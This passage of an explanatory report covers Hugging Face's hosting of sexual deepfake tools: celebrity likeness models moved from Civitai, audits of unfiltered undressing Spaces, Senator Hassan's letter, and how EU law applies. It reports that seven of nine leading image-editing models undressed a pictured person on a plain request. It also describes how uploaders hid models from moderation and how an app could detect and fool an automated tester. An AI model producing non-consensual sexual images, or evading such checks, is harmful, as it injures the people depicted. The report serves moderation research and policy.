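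Supply on the Hub is also concentrated. The top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, though this count includes repeat downloads by the same person. Staff could therefore affect much of the traffic by moderating a fairly small number of accounts, at least until other users uploaded copies of the models.

The research and security arguments justify access for people who can explain why they need it, and a gate with manual approval could provide that. But the model's author would decide which requests to approve, and an author who regards a model's refusals as censorship is unlikely to turn many people away.

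## Sexual deepfake tools and the duties of a host

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. Users organised on Discord to save copies of the models and upload them to the Hub. Some shared a program on the Hub that transferred the models in batches. 404 Media found that the Hub had more than 5,000 of these models by July.

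Models like these are usually LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that adjust an existing image model so that it reliably depicts one thing, in this case a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had already used metadata from thousands of downloadable model variants to study how easily people could get deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face.

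The uploaders hid the models they had moved to the Hub by giving them names like "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. People found them through a separate website, where they could enter a model's old Civitai name or link, or its hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents). The website showed sample images and linked to the copies on the Hub. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had collected data on at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai deleted, and they gave their list to 404 Media. A 404 Media reporter used the website to look up models from the list and followed the links to the Hub.

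Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, which are likely to miss these models. A visitor has no reason to report a page called "Test model", and the woman whose face the model reproduces is unlikely to find it. Hugging Face could search for copies itself by automatically checking uploads against the Zurich list, since an unaltered copy has the same hash as the original. This would work at least until uploaders started making small changes to the files.

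### When does a likeness model break the rules?

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without consent but has no explicit rule against models that reproduce a real person's appearance, so finding such a model would not by itself give staff grounds to remove it. The same LoRA can help produce an ordinary portrait or pornography, depending on the user's request and the image model they combine it with. Two of the likeness models on the Hub depicted Russia's president, whom people might well want to mock. But the vast majority depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had earlier shown that people used such models on Civitai to make non-consensual pornography.

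Consent is supposed to be the core value of Hugging Face's content policy, yet the policy lets anyone upload a model of a private individual without asking that person. Requiring the person's permission, with an exception for satire of public figures, would fit the company's stated principles better.

In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of other models whose filenames made clear they were for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Many were designed to work with a pornographic image generator. One, which had been on the Hub for almost five months, was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in its previews. Models like these break the consent rule on any reasonable reading.

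Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. It told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. After Transformer sent links to the models, the company removed some but left others up, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that a single user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and senior figures from both US parties. By then Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from the accounts in the 2025 investigation, but most of those accounts still existed. Since a handful of users had uploaded much of the celebrity material, suspending them would probably have achieved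 more than deleting the content a journalist had sent links to.

### Undressing apps in the browser

People need some technical skill to use a LoRA, but only a browser to use a Space. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined how easily people could use Spaces to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reported three studies.

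The first looked for safeguards in the apps' code. On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produced images or video. Senator Maggie Hassan, in a letter on the letterhead of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), put the number reviewed at nearly 500. Only 3%, or about 15 Spaces, checked their outputs, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. Most of the Spaces that checked outputs used a ready-made checker from the image model Stable Diffusion, which examines the finished picture and returns an error if it is sexually explicit.

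A Space without a filter in its code is not necessarily dangerous. Its model may be unable to produce nudity, or the Space may send requests to an outside service that has its own filter. GLM-5.2 could also have misread some of the code, and the researchers gave no error rate.

The second study therefore tested the models themselves. The researchers took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest by default. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain instruction to undress her, without trying to trick the model, and seven complied. The sample is small, but these models power the apps that visitors browsing the category see first.

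For the third study, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces and logged what people asked for over one week. The Spaces returned a generic error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which they classified with Google's Gemma 4 model. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

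| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

In August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) gave a lower figure for children, "up to 4.5% of cases". Most of the difference is probably because this figure is a share of all requests instead of sexual requests only. But 53 of the 1,081 requests is 4.9%, and 4.5% would be about 49 requests. The paper does not explain the remaining difference.

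Only 3.6% of the requests involved celebrities or other recognisable people, so most of the pictures showed people unknown to the public. Some may have been AI-generated, but the researchers could not say how many.

The 73% figure is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many people who use image-editing Spaces want sexual pictures. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or IP addresses, so they could not tell how many people sent the requests. Someone who got an error message and kept rewording the request could be counted several times. The researchers checked a sample of Gemma's classifications by hand but did not publish how accurate they were. They also did not say how many decoy Spaces they ran, and the audit left out private and gated Spaces.

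Bouchaud and Semenzin called their figure a lower bound because they had not advertised the decoys as tools for sexual images. That is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise themselves this way, but the share could be lower on a well-known Space with a reputation for restoring old photographs. Unfamiliar Spaces may attract more people whom mainstream apps have refused, since anyone who just wants to remove a background can use those apps. Even so, a few unadvertised Spaces received hundreds of requests to undress women in a week, which shows that the demand is real.

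The audit also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. On its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics accused the platform of helping users "compare, benchmark and optimize" these tools. The posts should be much easier to moderate than models, because staff only have to read them.

### Can Hugging Face check its Spaces?

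Hassan's letter, citing WIRED, says Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards adopted by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said checking every prompt and output on the Hub was technically impossible.

That may be literally true, because a Space can run almost any code its author writes, and one filter could not handle every kind of input and output. But Hugging Face does not need to filter every Space to check the most popular tools for editing photographs of people.

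Bouchaud and Faddoul built a prototype to show that such checks are possible. They found that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework for building AI demos. Programs can operate almost any Gradio app without a browser, so an automated tester can submit a picture and an instruction and collect the result.

The tester then checks whether the edited picture shows the same person and whether it is sexual. Face-recognition software such as ArcFace can measure how similar the faces are before and after editing. A program such as NudeNet can detect exposed body parts, or a broader image classifier can classify the whole picture. A Space that returns a sexual picture with the original face can produce NCII. A nudity detector alone would also flag pictures of invented people and pictures made with consent.

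In August 2026 the prototype found "multiple" Spaces that could digitally undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul did not publish how many Spaces it tested, how many it flagged or how often it was wrong. Automated testing can therefore find some of these Spaces, but without those figures it is hard to judge how well the method would work across the Hub. Bouchaud and Faddoul could have estimated the prototype's error rate by running it on Spaces already tested by hand.

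The test can fail in some predictable ways. The tester needs a cut-off for how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A nudity detector can miss a picture of a clothed woman in a sexual pose, which some users of the decoys had asked for. The method also misses apps that generate a celebrity from her name alone, because there is no original picture to compare, and it can't query some Spaces built without Gradio. An uploader who knew about the test could try to recognise it and return a harmless picture.

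Seven of the nine leading models would undress someone on request, so removing every Space that fails the test might remove most of the popular image editors, which people also use for ordinary work. It would be better to tell the owners to add an output check and to pause any Space that still failed after a deadline. Hugging Face owns Gradio, so it could build the check and supply it to owners. It would then have to repeat the tests, since an owner could later delete the check.

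Hugging Face cannot control what people do with a LoRA they have downloaded, but a Space usually runs on computers that the company provides, often for free. When those computers generate the image, Hugging Face's claim to be only a host is weak. Some Spaces send the work to another company, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

Users could still download the models and run them at home, as they could with GPT-4chan after its demo closed. But removing the easy way to use them matters much more for sexual deepfakes. The main fear with GPT-4chan in 2022 was a bot army, which needed programmers anyway, whereas someone with no technical skill may be able to make a fake nude of a classmate, and a single image can do serious harm.

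Hassan's letter quotes an AI Forensics researcher who told WIRED that lacking "the means or will to moderate" these tools should not excuse Hugging Face from responsibility for their "predictable outcomes". The letter also cites a 2025 article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argued that companies controlling generative AI infrastructure should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity. This standard is modest, and Hugging Face had known about the likeness models for a year before the audit.

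### Hassan's letter and the French referral

Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after the audit came out. She asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public, and whether Hugging Face had ever tried filtering prompts or outputs. If it had tried, she wanted to know exactly what had prevented it from filtering them. She also asked how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making NCII, how many it had removed, and how a victim could notify it.

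She set a deadline of 20 August. As ranking member, she leads the minority party's side of the committee, and her letter was a request, not a subpoena. Neither she nor Hugging Face appears to have published a reply, and the company does not seem to have announced a new safeguard for image-editing Spaces since.

She had little American law to enforce against the tools themselves. Transformer explained in June that sharing NCII is illegal in the United States and Britain, and that creating it is illegal in Britain and some US states. Neither country had a ban in force on distributing the tools, though Britain had passed one.

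France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service that takes reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 30 July that the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. No enforcement action against Hugging Face over these tools appears to have followed by early December.

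### Does the EU ban cover a host?

The EU has amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce NCII or child sexual abuse material. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bans began to apply only days ago, on 2 December, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

According to the recitals, or explanatory introduction, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider can break the ban by offering either a system intended to make the forbidden material or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without reasonable and adequate safeguards. An unfiltered general image editor that undresses people on a plain request seems to fit the second description. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

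The recitals do not mention model hosts. Under the AI Act, a provider is broadly someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. For most Spaces, the provider is the author, not Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be the provider of apps it developed and published itself, but running someone else's app on its computers does not obviously make it one. One recital refers to providers that keep control of a system "through a platform or a web interface" and suggests that they could track misuse. Hugging Face can do this with Spaces, but the recital applies to companies that are already providers, so it doesn't settle who counts as one.

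The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a more promising route. It generally protects hosts from liability for users' illegal content until they know about it, after which they must act quickly to keep that protection. If a Space is illegal under the new ban, a specific notice about it could oblige Hugging Face to disable it or risk liability. The ban would then affect the company indirectly, through notices about individual Spaces, and Hugging Face would have no general duty to look for others.

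The ban is harder to apply to LoRAs because it covers AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when something else is added, such as a user interface. A Space has an interface, but a LoRA does nothing on its own, so its uploader could argue that the ban does not cover it, even if the filename makes a sexual purpose clear. Publishing a complete system as open source does not avoid the ban, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices.

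The ban also leaves out some of what users asked the decoys for. It covers realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so a picture of a clothed woman in a suggestive pose would normally fall outside it. In the audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin said the wording could be considered too narrow but called the ban a step forward. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, overstated this criticism by writing that the audit argued the ban would "miss the point".

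Official guidance may eventually settle some of these questions. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices do not cover the new bans.
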